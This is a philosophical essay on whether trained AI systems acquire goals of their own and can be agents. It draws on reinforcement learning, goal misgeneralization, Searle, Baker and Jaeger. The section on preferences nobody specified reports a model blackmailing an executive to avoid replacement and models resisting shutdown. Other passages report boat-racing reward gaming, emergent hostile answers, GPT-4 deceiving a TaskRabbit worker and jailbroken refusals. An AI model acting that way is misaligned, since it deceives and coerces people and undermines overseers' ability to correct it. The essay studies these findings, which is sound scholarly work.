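Developers train a system by choosing a measure of success and running an automatic procedure that changes the program until it scores well. Because the developers had a purpose, a critic such as Calderonio can say that the finished system only applies their criteria. But sometimes the system ends up pursuing something nobody asked for.

### Turing's reply to Lovelace

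In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what people know how to order. He wrote that machines often surprised him, because nobody can foresee every consequence of their own instructions. This is true, but a machine can be surprising without having goals. His better answer was to propose a learning machine. Engineers could build a simple "child machine" and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. A teacher would send it signals of reward and punishment, and it would become more likely to repeat whatever it had done just before a reward. Turing compared the machine's initial structure to heredity, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He had taught one such machine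 a few things, but he said his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Lovelace's remark fits neither such a pupil nor a neural network well, but the teacher still decides what to reward. A sceptic can therefore give up Lovelace's claim about a machine's abilities and keep the narrower claim that its trainers set its goals.

### From reward to policy

Reinforcement learning is the modern form of Turing's proposal. At each step, the system observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward and observes the next state. A rule that selects an action for each state is called a policy, and the aim is to find the policy that collects the most reward over a whole run. Nobody shows the system the correct action, whereas in supervised learning developers supply the correct output for every training example, such as the label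 "cat" for a picture of a cat.

An action may earn nothing at once and still be necessary for a large reward later. One common method, Q-learning, deals with this by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action it corrects the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ makes later rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones.

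Suppose a robot stands at a fork. On the left is a coin worth 1 point, which ends the run. On the right is an empty corridor that leads to a chest worth 10 points, which also ends the run. All estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. If the robot happens to go right and open the chest several times, its estimates change as follows:

| After run | Going right at the fork | Opening the chest |
|---|---|---|
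| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many | close to 9 | close to 10 |

The robot learns nothing about the fork on the first run, because it receives the points only at the chest. On the second run, the estimate for the chest raises the estimate for the corridor. Going left can never be worth more than 1, so a robot that chooses the highest estimate will now go right. After training, engineers can switch off the reward and freeze the estimates, and the robot will still head for the chest.

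What the designer wants, what the reward measures, and what the trained system pursues can all differ. In 2016 OpenAI described a boat-racing game in which the designers wanted the boat to win, but the score came from hitting targets along the course. The trained boat circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. It pursued the reward, but the reward did not match the designers' intention. A system can also fail to pursue the reward even when the reward matches that intention perfectly.

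### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this second failure. They used CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

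They found similar results in three other games:

| Rewarded in training | Changed for the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching cheese, always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the top right corner |
| Reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Opening chests with keys, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless |

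In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level, so training could not distinguish between them. Putting the coin in a random place on just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere if the coins in training were spread over the last fifth of the level.

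How often an agent collects the coin is a poor measure of whether it pursues the coin, since many coins lie on its path. In another repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin on 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent on 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A further test showed that one system can contain two unintended goals. The agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's preference, the agent would have stopped at the wall, but it went straight through all 114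 times it got there.

To distinguish pursuing a goal from simply making a mistake, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is pursuing some reward, perhaps not the intended one, or it is following an arbitrary rule with no aim. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a reward. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. This is a numerical version of Dennett's test, though the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

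### Preferences that nobody specified

Language models provide more recent evidence. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that larger models chose more consistently. The models showed some preferences that no developer would have requested, such as valuing lives in some countries more than in others. But the models had to choose, so the method could make a slight leaning in the wording look like a real preference.

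In another 2025 experiment, researchers instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of the same base model on them. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although its training data never mentioned owls. In a third experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. It then gave hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, saying for instance that AI should rule over humans. This did not happen when the training examples included a statement that the flawed code was for a security class. Both results show that training can produce dispositions that are hard to foresee from the data, but not that the models will work towards anything over a long period.

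Shutdown tests come closer to showing that a system has goals it acquired in training. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) cites reports of AI systems that protected their goals from change and took extreme measures to avoid being shut down. In Anthropic's best-known test, a model working for a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. But the researchers designed the situation to leave few alternatives, and in most versions they also assigned the model a goal. A system given any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, so resisting shutdown does not prove that it also acquired a goal in training. Some models resorted to blackmail even when their assigned goal did not conflict with the company's plans, which is harder to explain by that goal alone.

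There is also evidence that models pursue goals less single-mindedly than these cases suggest. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that are now more than a year old. It found that most were not fully goal-directed, though their goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), it is still an open question when attributing goals to such systems is justified.

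Even if a system clearly has a goal that nobody specified, that goal may not be its own. A payroll program with a misplaced minus sign may underpay everyone, which nobody wanted, but we would not call underpayment the program's own goal. The CoinRun agent differs because it finds its way to the end of levels it has never seen, but this alone is not enough to decide whether the goal is its own.

### Learning what actions are good for

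The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks the way a system learned can make it an agent with goals. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) starts from Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour governed by thought. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. Some state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and learning connects that state to pecking because of this correlation. For Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and the pecking is an action.

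Butlin objects that AlexNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, would also pass. Its internal pattern for pandas leads to the output "panda" because training strengthened that connection. Yet AlexNet does not seem to pursue anything. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so it cannot learn to give an answer for what it will lead to.

He therefore adds a requirement. An agent must have learned to produce its outputs through a process that is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the process takes account of how outputs affect later inputs and promotes some kind of feedback over a whole episode. Q-learning qualifies, because it passes credit for the chest back to the corridor. Several similar systems do not:

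- A robot with a hand-written route through a maze acts in a useful order but has learned nothing.
- A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best has learned something, but its choices do not change the situation it faces next.
- A network that learns by copying a reinforcement learner's moves may behave identically, but its own learning was only about matching the right output to each input.

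The last case shows how much Butlin's view depends on history. Two systems could make the same moves in every situation, yet only one would be an agent. On his view, a system also remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights, because its past learning continues to explain what it does.

Butlin distinguishes goals from functions. The heart's function is to pump blood, because hearts persisted through natural selection by doing so, but the heart has no goals. A reinforcement learner has goals because its history explains what the whole system does over a sequence of actions, not just what one part does. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further and argues that learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons, in a reasonable sense of the phrase.

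In 2022 he denied that language models trained only to predict the next word were agents, because their predictions did not affect the text they received next during training. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, where each step changes the model's next input. This training appears to meet his requirement. But in the abstract of his later paper *The agency in language agents*, he writes that systems built around language models are not obviously agents, because they choose their outputs by querying a language model.

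Butlin's account implies, oddly, that the CoinRun agent is failing when it runs past the coin. Its moves became habits because they led to reward, and the reward came from the coin, so judged by its history, its goal is to get the coin. Its present behaviour suggests instead that its goal is to go right, and that it is succeeding. The account can explain how a trained system comes to have a goal, but on this reading the goal is the one its trainers rewarded. Butlin says he is describing only minimal agency, not what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

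### Jaeger's argument that the goals are imposed

The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that no such learning process could give an algorithm goals of its own. He accepts that algorithms can have purposes, and even some autonomy in choosing between tasks without human help. But people supply the instructions, the objective, the data and the computational environment, so he concludes that an algorithm always acts on behalf of somebody else, "or it does not act at all". He thinks machine learning obscures this because people specify the objectives so indirectly. Somebody still chose a language model's task, even if it is as general as finding patterns in text to complete sentences.

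Jaeger conflates where a goal comes from with whom it serves. Langosco and colleagues supplied everything that shaped the CoinRun agent, but when it ran past the coin, it was not acting on their behalf or anyone else's. An outside source also does not make a goal somebody else's, because people's goals have outside sources too. Evolution gave us hunger, fear and attachment to our children, and upbringing gives many people a religion or an ambition. Langosco and colleagues compare their result to humans, whom natural selection shaped for reproductive success but who tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible.

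The philosopher Chandra Sripada develops the comparison in slides for a talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. He supposes that a reinforcement learner gets a reward for cheese and none for grapes. It may choose grapes by accident, or because it does not know what the choice leads to, but it cannot choose them knowingly and competently. It also cannot learn to prefer them, because its learning measures success by the reward function. Adding a second reward function to select the first would only raise the same problem about the second. Sripada concludes that such an agent is not truly responsible for bad actions if someone gave it a bad reward function.

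He also points out that many cognitive scientists think people are reinforcement learners whose innate rewards are set by biology, as a machine's are set by its designer. Upbringing then determines what those rewards become attached to. A boy who is born to enjoy companionship and displays of athleticism, and who watches football with his father, may come to care whether the Detroit Lions win. Sripada regards it as an open question whether people work this way. If they do, his argument would deny them moral responsibility too, and so could not be used to separate machines from people.

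Shepherds deliberately bred border collies to herd for their own benefit, yet we still regard the urge to herd as the dog's. A collie that tries to round up children in a park is not acting on behalf of any shepherd. This counts against the objection that our goals are our own only because evolution, unlike a programmer, is not an agent and has no purposes for us to serve.

Jaeger treats organisms as special for a different reason. An organism's most basic goal is to stay alive, and this goal comes from the way it continually produces itself. In his words, "nobody told it to do so". Evolution may shape how a bacterium looks for food, but food matters to the bacterium because it would cease to exist without it. On this view, the collie's herding is its own because the collie is an animal whose survival is already at stake.

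That position is consistent, but it makes the origin of the objective irrelevant. A collie would be an agent even though its drive was imposed, and a program that acquired its objective without human help would not be one unless it also produced itself. Jaeger's case therefore depends on self-production, and the developers' choice of training objective adds little to it.

### Sarma's two conditions for agency

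In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) objects to training by optimisation itself, whoever chooses the objective. Sarma defines an agent as a system that can be governed by norms, such as not asserting something without adequate evidence. This requires two capacities.

Sarma calls the first requirement incommensurability. An agent must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit, however large, can compensate for crossing them. A large penalty for crossing one does not meet this requirement, because a large enough reward could still outweigh it.

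The other capacity, "apophatic responsiveness", is the ability to stop when such a boundary is under threat. The decision to stop must not come from comparing expected rewards. Sarma's example is a pilot in a storm whose instruments contradict one another. An autopilot would keep calculating from the bad readings, whereas the pilot stops because continuing is impermissible. Sarma supports this condition with a regress argument. If a system must use reasoning to discover that its reasoning is faulty, it relies on the ability that is in doubt, and a monitor added to check that reasoning would need another monitor to check it, and so on. Sarma concludes that the signal to stop must interrupt the reasoning directly, as pain makes a person pull a hand away from a stove.

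Sarma argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, can neither refuse to trade one value for another nor stop for a reason outside its scoring. Developers first train a model to predict text. People then rank its answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings by giving each answer a single score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. That score combines accuracy, politeness and safety, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. A refusal is just another output, Sarma says, which the system produces when refusing scores best.

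The argument fits some familiar failures. Chatbots agree with users' false statements, and people can talk them out of refusals with cleverly worded prompts. In a 2023 lawsuit, lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented and had assured them were real. These failures show that the boundaries in such systems are often weak. Sarma makes the stronger claim that no amount of further training could make them firm.

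### Whether training makes a system a maximiser

The stronger claim requires that an optimised system is itself always maximising something. Sarma describes such systems as ones whose every step "is exhaustively determined by maximizing an objective function". But a chatbot does not normally use the reward model when it answers a user. The reward model helped to set the network's weights during training, and the network now computes probabilities from those weights. A trained system's behaviour can also differ greatly from its training objective. Training maximised the CoinRun agent's reward for coins, but the resulting agent ran past them.

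Every deterministic machine is a maximiser in one sense, because we can always define a function that gives 1 to whatever the machine does and 0 to everything else. A chatbot, at least one that always picks the likeliest next token, can be said to maximise that token's probability in the same sense. Sarma makes much the same point when defending human agency against theories that describe all behaviour as optimisation, arguing that such a description can fit anything.

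A single training score also need not leave an exchange rate in the finished system. The logic gate networks that Petersen and colleagues trained learned by reducing a single measure of error, but each ended up as an ordinary circuit. Such a circuit could contain the rule:

answer = useful AND NOT forbidden

When "forbidden" is 1, the output is 0, however useful the answer would be. Nothing about optimisation prevents a system from learning such a rule, though training might not find it, or might teach the system to recognise the wrong things as forbidden. A related suggestion is to rank one objective strictly above another. Sarma objects that the point at which the system turns to the lower objective shows when the higher one becomes tradeable. This seems mistaken, because a driver who rules out every route through a closed road and then takes the fastest of the rest has not weighed the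 closure against speed.

Some systems maximise while they run. A chess program searches for the move with the highest score, and some reinforcement learners calculate the total reward of each possible sequence of actions before they choose. Sarma's argument applies most directly to these systems, although a designer can remove forbidden options before the search begins. Sarma would call that external management and add that no finite list of prohibitions can capture a norm that must apply in unforeseen situations. That may be right, but it is an objection to lists of rules, and a system produced by optimisation could go beyond such a list.

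Humans are also products of optimisation, by natural selection. Sarma answers this objection by saying that selection made people "adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers". We carry out the tendencies that helped our ancestors to reproduce, such as a taste for sugar, without calculating what would help us reproduce now. The same reasoning applies to a trained network, since it carries out the tendencies that earned reward in training. To treat the network differently, Sarma would have to show that its internal workings maximise the training objective.

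Observing failures will not settle the matter either. Sarma holds that outside observation can show that a system lacks the required alarm, but never that it has one. Sarma treats a human professional's failure to stop at a boundary as a lapse by someone who has the capacity, but treats a chatbot's failure as evidence that it has no such capacity. This difference in treatment depends on the claim about architecture, so the failures cannot also be used to prove that claim.

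Even if Sarma is right about optimisation, that doesn't show whether a system built on Boolean logic can be an agent. Sarma states that the two conditions apply equally to biological, artificial and institutional systems, and leaves open whether engineers could build an artificial system that meets them. Sarma compares the alarm to a watchdog timer, a device that restarts a computer when its main program hangs, but thinks a real agent's alarm would have to be integrated into the agent and respond to norms. Still, a watchdog timer consists of a counter and a few logic gates, and it interrupts a program without weighing any rewards.

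## Meaning, intention and deciding what is relevant

A thermostat switches a boiler on without knowing what a boiler is. Many critics think every computer is in the same position, whatever its goals are and wherever they came from. A computer handles symbols according to rules, and these critics believe acting requires more than that. Some say it requires understanding what the symbols mean. Others say it requires a sense of oneself as the one who acts, or an ability to tell what matters in a situation.

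### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument about meaning in 1980. He imagined that he is locked in a room and knows no Chinese, while people outside pass in questions written in Chinese. An English rulebook tells him which characters to pass back, based only on the shapes of the characters he receives. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker. Searle does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

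This bears on action because some actions, such as promising, require knowing what one is saying. Suppose someone outside asks for help with moving house, and Searle follows the rulebook and writes the Chinese for "I'll be there on Saturday". He has not promised anything, because he does not know what the message says. If nothing else in the room understands it either, nobody has made a promise.

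According to the systems reply, Searle is only one component, like a processor, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that a person has access to everything that goes on inside him. The man could write a correct answer if someone asked him in Chinese what he had just written, but he couldn't say if someone asked him in English. His ignorance therefore doesn't show that the larger system is ignorant, just as the lamp-seeking robot can find lamps although none of its gates can. Defenders of the reply still have to show that the system understands and explain what its understanding consists of.

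In the robot reply, the program controls a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols have causal connections with things. Searle answered that the man in the room would simply receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera or that some of those he passed out moved the arms. Searle also remarked that adding relations with the outside world gives up the idea that understanding is purely a matter of handling symbols.

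That remark limits what the Chinese room can show about agents, which always have such relations. The lamp-seeker's stored bit carries information about the lamp only because of how the sensors are wired, and swapping the sensors would reverse its meaning. Searle is right that the gates alone do not determine what the bit stands for, but a working robot also has sensors. Rapaport (2023) points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that Searle counted our own bodies and brains as machines, so Searle did not object to machines as such. He thought that brains have causal powers that running a program cannot supply.

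### Baker on intentions and the word "I"

Someone can understand every word of an instruction and still not realise that it applies to her. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, builds an argument about action on this kind of case:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines have no such perspective, so they are not agents.

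She explains "irreducible" with a story about a millionaire, J. Johnson. Kidnappers hit him on the head, and he forgets who he is and ends up working on a sheep farm. He reads in the newspaper that J. Johnson is missing, and believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but that he himself is not. Then he wins the lottery, and the newspaper reports that J. Johnson's fortune is gone. Now he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not. A thought about oneself as "I" is therefore different from a thought about the person who happens to be oneself.

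Baker treats the premise about intentions as a definition, and a demanding one. She says that dogs and chimpanzees do things intentionally but cannot formulate the thoughts that "full-fledged agency" requires. A computer that lacked such thoughts might therefore still act intentionally, as a dog does. Yet she concludes that machines cannot engage in intentional behaviour of any kind, which does not follow from their lacking these thoughts. On her view, GPT-4's false statement to the TaskRabbit worker was not a lie, because a lie requires an intention to deceive.

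Baker's second premise is more convincing, at least for people. Following the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, she holds that to intend is to endorse a thought such as "I shall do A", which connects an idea of oneself with an idea of an action. If Johnson reads that J. Johnson must sign a document by Friday, he won't act on it until he realises that he is J. Johnson. The premise is compatible with determinism. It requires only that agents not regard the things they have intentions about as settled regardless of what they intend.

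The hardest part is showing that machines lack this first-person perspective. Baker argues that nobody could program it, because no rule leads from facts about a person to the thought "that person is me". Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads, and that he had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not realize that he was Laius's killer. However, if people don't reach their first-person thoughts by following such a rule, a machine need not do so either. A robot doesn't have to infer whose battery its gauge measures if the gauge is connected directly to its steering circuit.

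She also imagines a computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and about another computer, R. Q answers correctly when it uses names, but when it uses "I", it answers as if it were R. No self-conscious speaker could take "I" to refer to somebody else. But the example shows only that one badly programmed machine would misuse the word. Some young children say "you" when they mean themselves, and their parents don't conclude that the children can't tell themselves from other people.

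Baker's central evidence is that we never need a phrase like "it itself" to describe a computer. In her view, "Q believes that it is overheating" means no more than "Q believes that Q is overheating". A variation on the Johnson story suggests that we sometimes do need such a phrase. Suppose 20 identical warehouse robots share a list of their battery levels, and robot 7 loses the record of its own number. When the list shows that robot 7 is nearly out of power, robot 7 stores this information but carries on working. When its own gauge reads low, it drives to the charger. To explain the difference, we have to distinguish the information that robot 7 needs charging from the information that it itself needs charging. Baker allows, for the sake of argument, that computers have thoughts in a weak sense, as internal states with propositional content, and in that sense the robot can have both thoughts.

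Baker might say that the robot has no real point of view. She holds that nobody can list observable conditions that would guarantee a first-person perspective, just as nobody can do so for other people's minds. But that makes it equally hard to establish that a machine lacks such a perspective, and she says her argument leaves open the possibility that we could be justified in attributing one to a machine.

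### The frame problem

Baker also relies on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued that the world does not come divided into separate facts that a program could take as input. He was criticizing the symbolic AI of the 1960s, which had a difficulty of this kind. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 and called it the frame problem. A program that reasons by strict logic needs statements of what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Painting a box, for example, changes its colour but not its position. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, the program could need nearly 100,000 statements that a property stays the same.

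Logicians later found ways round this, mainly by letting programs assume that things stay as they are unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Philosophers took up the broader problem of how a system can pick out the few facts that matter without first examining all the others. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, which separates relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, is still outside the room, working through thousands of facts to ignore, when the bomb explodes.

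In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that people avoid this predicament because they don't start from a list of facts. A skilled driver immediately sees a patch of ice as dangerous because of her experience and her bodily sense of how cars behave. If she had to apply a rule to recognise the situation, she would need another rule for when to apply the first, and so on. This was a strong objection to programs made of explicit rules, but it is weaker against neural networks, which learn from examples what to respond to. Dreyfus saw networks as more promising, but he doubted that one would generalise as people do unless it shared something like our bodies and needs.

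### Whether a machine would have to copy the brain

In 2023 Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, tried to extend Dreyfus's conclusion to all software, including future software. They think he was right about symbolic AI, but they replace his philosophy with the mathematics of complex systems. They argue that building a machine with human-level general intelligence requires emulating the human brain and nervous system in software. Emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system, so they conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They do not expect any machine to match even the general abilities of a crow.

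Landgrebe and Smith give turbulence as one of their simplest examples of a complex system. Such systems are often "non-ergodic", which means that averages over time and space lose essential information about them. A statistical model of a system's past behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to what it does next. Landgrebe and Smith compare the hope of modelling the brain with the hope of building a perpetual motion machine.

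Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". Perhaps nobody yet knows how to model a complex system, but this doesn't show that no method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith offer nothing comparable to Turing's proof about the halting problem. To support their claim that the necessary mathematics will never be developed, they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, which Rapaport regards as an appeal to authority.

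Rapaport also denies that a machine would have to emulate a brain. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the steps of a process, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. For example, two programs can sort the same list by different steps. A machine also only has to perform within the range of human ability, and people are far from perfect. Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars with the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers don't offer that either. Rapaport would instead compare how many serious accidents the cars and human drivers have.

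Landgrebe and Smith deny that their argument demands perfection. They say mathematics cannot model any complex system well enough, even a parrot that solves an unfamiliar problem while looking for food. That limit matters only if engineers have to model the parrot, and the premise that emulation is the only route is the least secure part of the argument. Developers trained today's language models without a mathematical model of anybody's brain. Rapaport quotes the book's claim that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation. Chatbots still make mistakes, but they now respond sensibly in a very wide range of conversations that nobody collected beforehand. Even if general intelligence is impossible for machines, they might still be agents, because a dog is an agent without human-level intelligence.

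Rapaport also thinks a model of the world has to be partial to be useful. He quotes the philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that anyone who ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed to act. If so, a machine needs some way to determine what to ignore, which leads back to the frame problem.

### Large worlds and small worlds

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that only living things can truly decide what is relevant. They borrow the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, where somebody has defined every option and variable in advance, and large worlds, where nobody has. Chess is a small world because its rules specify the pieces, the moves and what counts as winning. A driver whose car breaks down on the way to a wedding is in a large world. She might try to mend the engine, flag down a tractor or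 phone the bride, but nobody has listed her options or specified whether her problem is the car, the wedding or the approaching storm.

Organisms live in large worlds, where clear signals are rare and new situations keep arising. What matters to an organism depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. Jaeger and colleagues compare a paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating tiny hairs, with a porpoise. Both live in water, but the paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. Water's viscosity has little effect on the porpoise, which needs a streamlined body instead.

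Jaeger and colleagues argue that an organism has to settle what is relevant before it can reason about anything. In Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's classic theory of problem solving, a problem consists of a starting state, a goal, a set of available actions and some constraints. The stranded driver has none of these until she has decided what her problem is. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, can shorten a search by ignoring most of the information. But she can only choose a suitable heuristic if she recognises which past situations this one resembles. That requires her to have already picked out the features that matter, so heuristics can't explain how she first decides what is relevant.

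Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons to think that an algorithm could not completely make this earlier choice. Nobody can list all the features of a large world that might become relevant, because there is no end to the ways of dividing it up. The relevant features also share no property that a program could test for. A match and the smell of gas are both relevant to someone lighting a stove, but they have nothing else in common that would explain why. Knowing one relevant feature is generally not enough to deduce another. Finally, treating the choice as a search leads to a regress, because the program would first have to search for the limits of that search.

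They call the process of picking out what matters "relevance realization", and they identify it with formalisation, which means turning an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. They argue that an algorithm always works within a formal frame that a programmer has provided. They think this is true even of unsupervised learning, where a program looks for patterns in unlabelled data, because the programmer still provides the frame, only less directly.

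Jaeger and colleagues explain how organisms decide what is relevant in terms of goals, actions and affordances. An affordance is something the surroundings offer to a particular agent, as an open door offers a way through. A bacterium may find sugar and a toxin in the same place, which gives it a reason to approach and a reason to leave. Whichever way it swims, it will encounter new opportunities and dangers, and these change which goals are worth pursuing and which actions are useful. In more flexible animals, the range of actions also changes as they learn. None of the three elements exists independently of the others, and what is possible next depends on what has just happened. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that nobody can define all the possibilities in advance, the way the rules of chess define every legal move. They argue that no algorithm can therefore fully capture the process, and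 that agency is not computation because it depends on this process.

They compare this limit with Gödel's theorem, but only as an analogy. They also cite the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that algorithmic models of living systems must be incomplete because the processes in a cell produce one another in a closed loop. Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart disputed this in 2009. They expressed Rosen's loop in the lambda calculus, a formal language with the same power as a Turing machine, and argued that nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating it.

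### New uses for old objects

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, make a related argument about one kind of affordance, the use of an object by an agent. Kauffman's favourite example in other writings is a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape off putty, and if tied to a stick it can spear fish. One cannot deduce its use for spearing fish from its use for opening tins, and no list of its uses would be complete. Roli and colleagues conclude that algorithms cannot deal with such uses and that only organisms can exploit new ones.

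The lack of a complete list isn't enough to support the conclusion. Nobody can list every English sentence either, but a program can recognise and produce sentences that nobody has written before. Roli and colleagues could reply that grammar generates the sentences, whereas no rule generates all the uses of a screwdriver. That may be true, but people don't know all the uses either, and a robot that needs to open a tin only has to find one that works, perhaps by trying out whatever is within reach.

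Automatic searches have found uses that nobody listed. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which an evolutionary program rearranged the connections between real transistors, looking for a circuit that produced a regular oscillation. Some of the successful circuits picked up and amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating an oscillation themselves, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The experimenters had not provided a radio receiver or thought of the tracks as an aerial. Roli and colleagues could fairly object that the experimenters had chosen the goal and that the program did not understand what it had found. But the experiment counts against the claim that only organisms can exploit a new affordance, unless exploiting it requires a goal of one's own.

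A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Thoughts on paper "How Organisms Come to Know the World"* also objected to the claim that machines perform no actions arising from the history of their internal organisation. The commenter argued that a language model has such a history in its weights, and a shorter one in the text it is currently processing. This is a good reply if "history" just means memory, but a weaker one if it means the history of a body that has built and repaired itself.

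### From formal limits to limits on machines

Even if Jaeger and colleagues are right that no algorithm fully captures how organisms pick out what matters, it does not necessarily follow that no machine running algorithms can behave as organisms do. Describing a process completely is different from doing the same job. Nobody has a complete formal description of how one nurse notices that a patient is getting worse, but another nurse can notice it too. Jaeger and colleagues say that their argument reveals limits on "our ability to *explain* living systems", which are not automatically limits on what engineers can build or train.

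A physical robot's program determines how it responds to each input, but not which inputs it will receive. A camera with a million pixels and eight bits per pixel has a fixed image format, but it can produce 2^8,000,000 different images, hardly any of which its designers have considered. Similarly, a language model's tokens are fixed before its release, but someone can use them to describe a device invented yesterday. A program limited to a small set of symbols can therefore still have to deal with a wide range of things its designers didn't anticipate.

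Jaeger and colleagues might object that the format is itself a frame somebody else has imposed. They raise a similar objection to theories on which the brain monitors a fixed set of sensory channels, asking how a limited being could establish those channels. But people also have a largely fixed format. The light-sensitive cells in a human eye respond only to some wavelengths, and nobody chooses them. Evolution and development established these channels for us, as engineers do for a robot. If inheriting channels doesn't confine a person to a small world, it is hard to see why getting them from an engineer should confine a robot to one.

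In principle, a sufficiently large state machine could behave just as an animal does. Because of noise, an animal can distinguish only a finite number of patterns of stimulation in any short period, and it lives for a finite time. A gigantic but finite table could therefore give its response, or the probabilities of its responses, to every sequence of patterns it could meet in its life, and the machine could follow that table. Nobody could write the table out, and Jaeger and colleagues would add that nobody could know in advance what belongs in it. Both points are true, but they concern what designers can know and don't identify anything the animal does that a machine could not do. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the table describes the animal's world only as patterns of stimulation and omits what the patterns mean to the animal. That may be a reason to deny that the machine is an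 agent in the same sense, but it doesn't imply any difference in behaviour.

The regress argument applies to organisms too. If choosing what is relevant always required an earlier choice, no animal could ever begin. Jaeger and colleagues use evolution to stop the regress. They say a bacterium doesn't intend anything or know how it selects its actions. It has "evolved habits" with little flexibility, which come from countless generations of trial and error among its ancestors. Jaeger and colleagues count this as a basic form of relevance realization. Many bacteria find food by following a rule that is roughly to keep swimming while the concentration of food rises and otherwise change direction at random. A few logic gates, some memory and a source of random bits could carry out the same rule.

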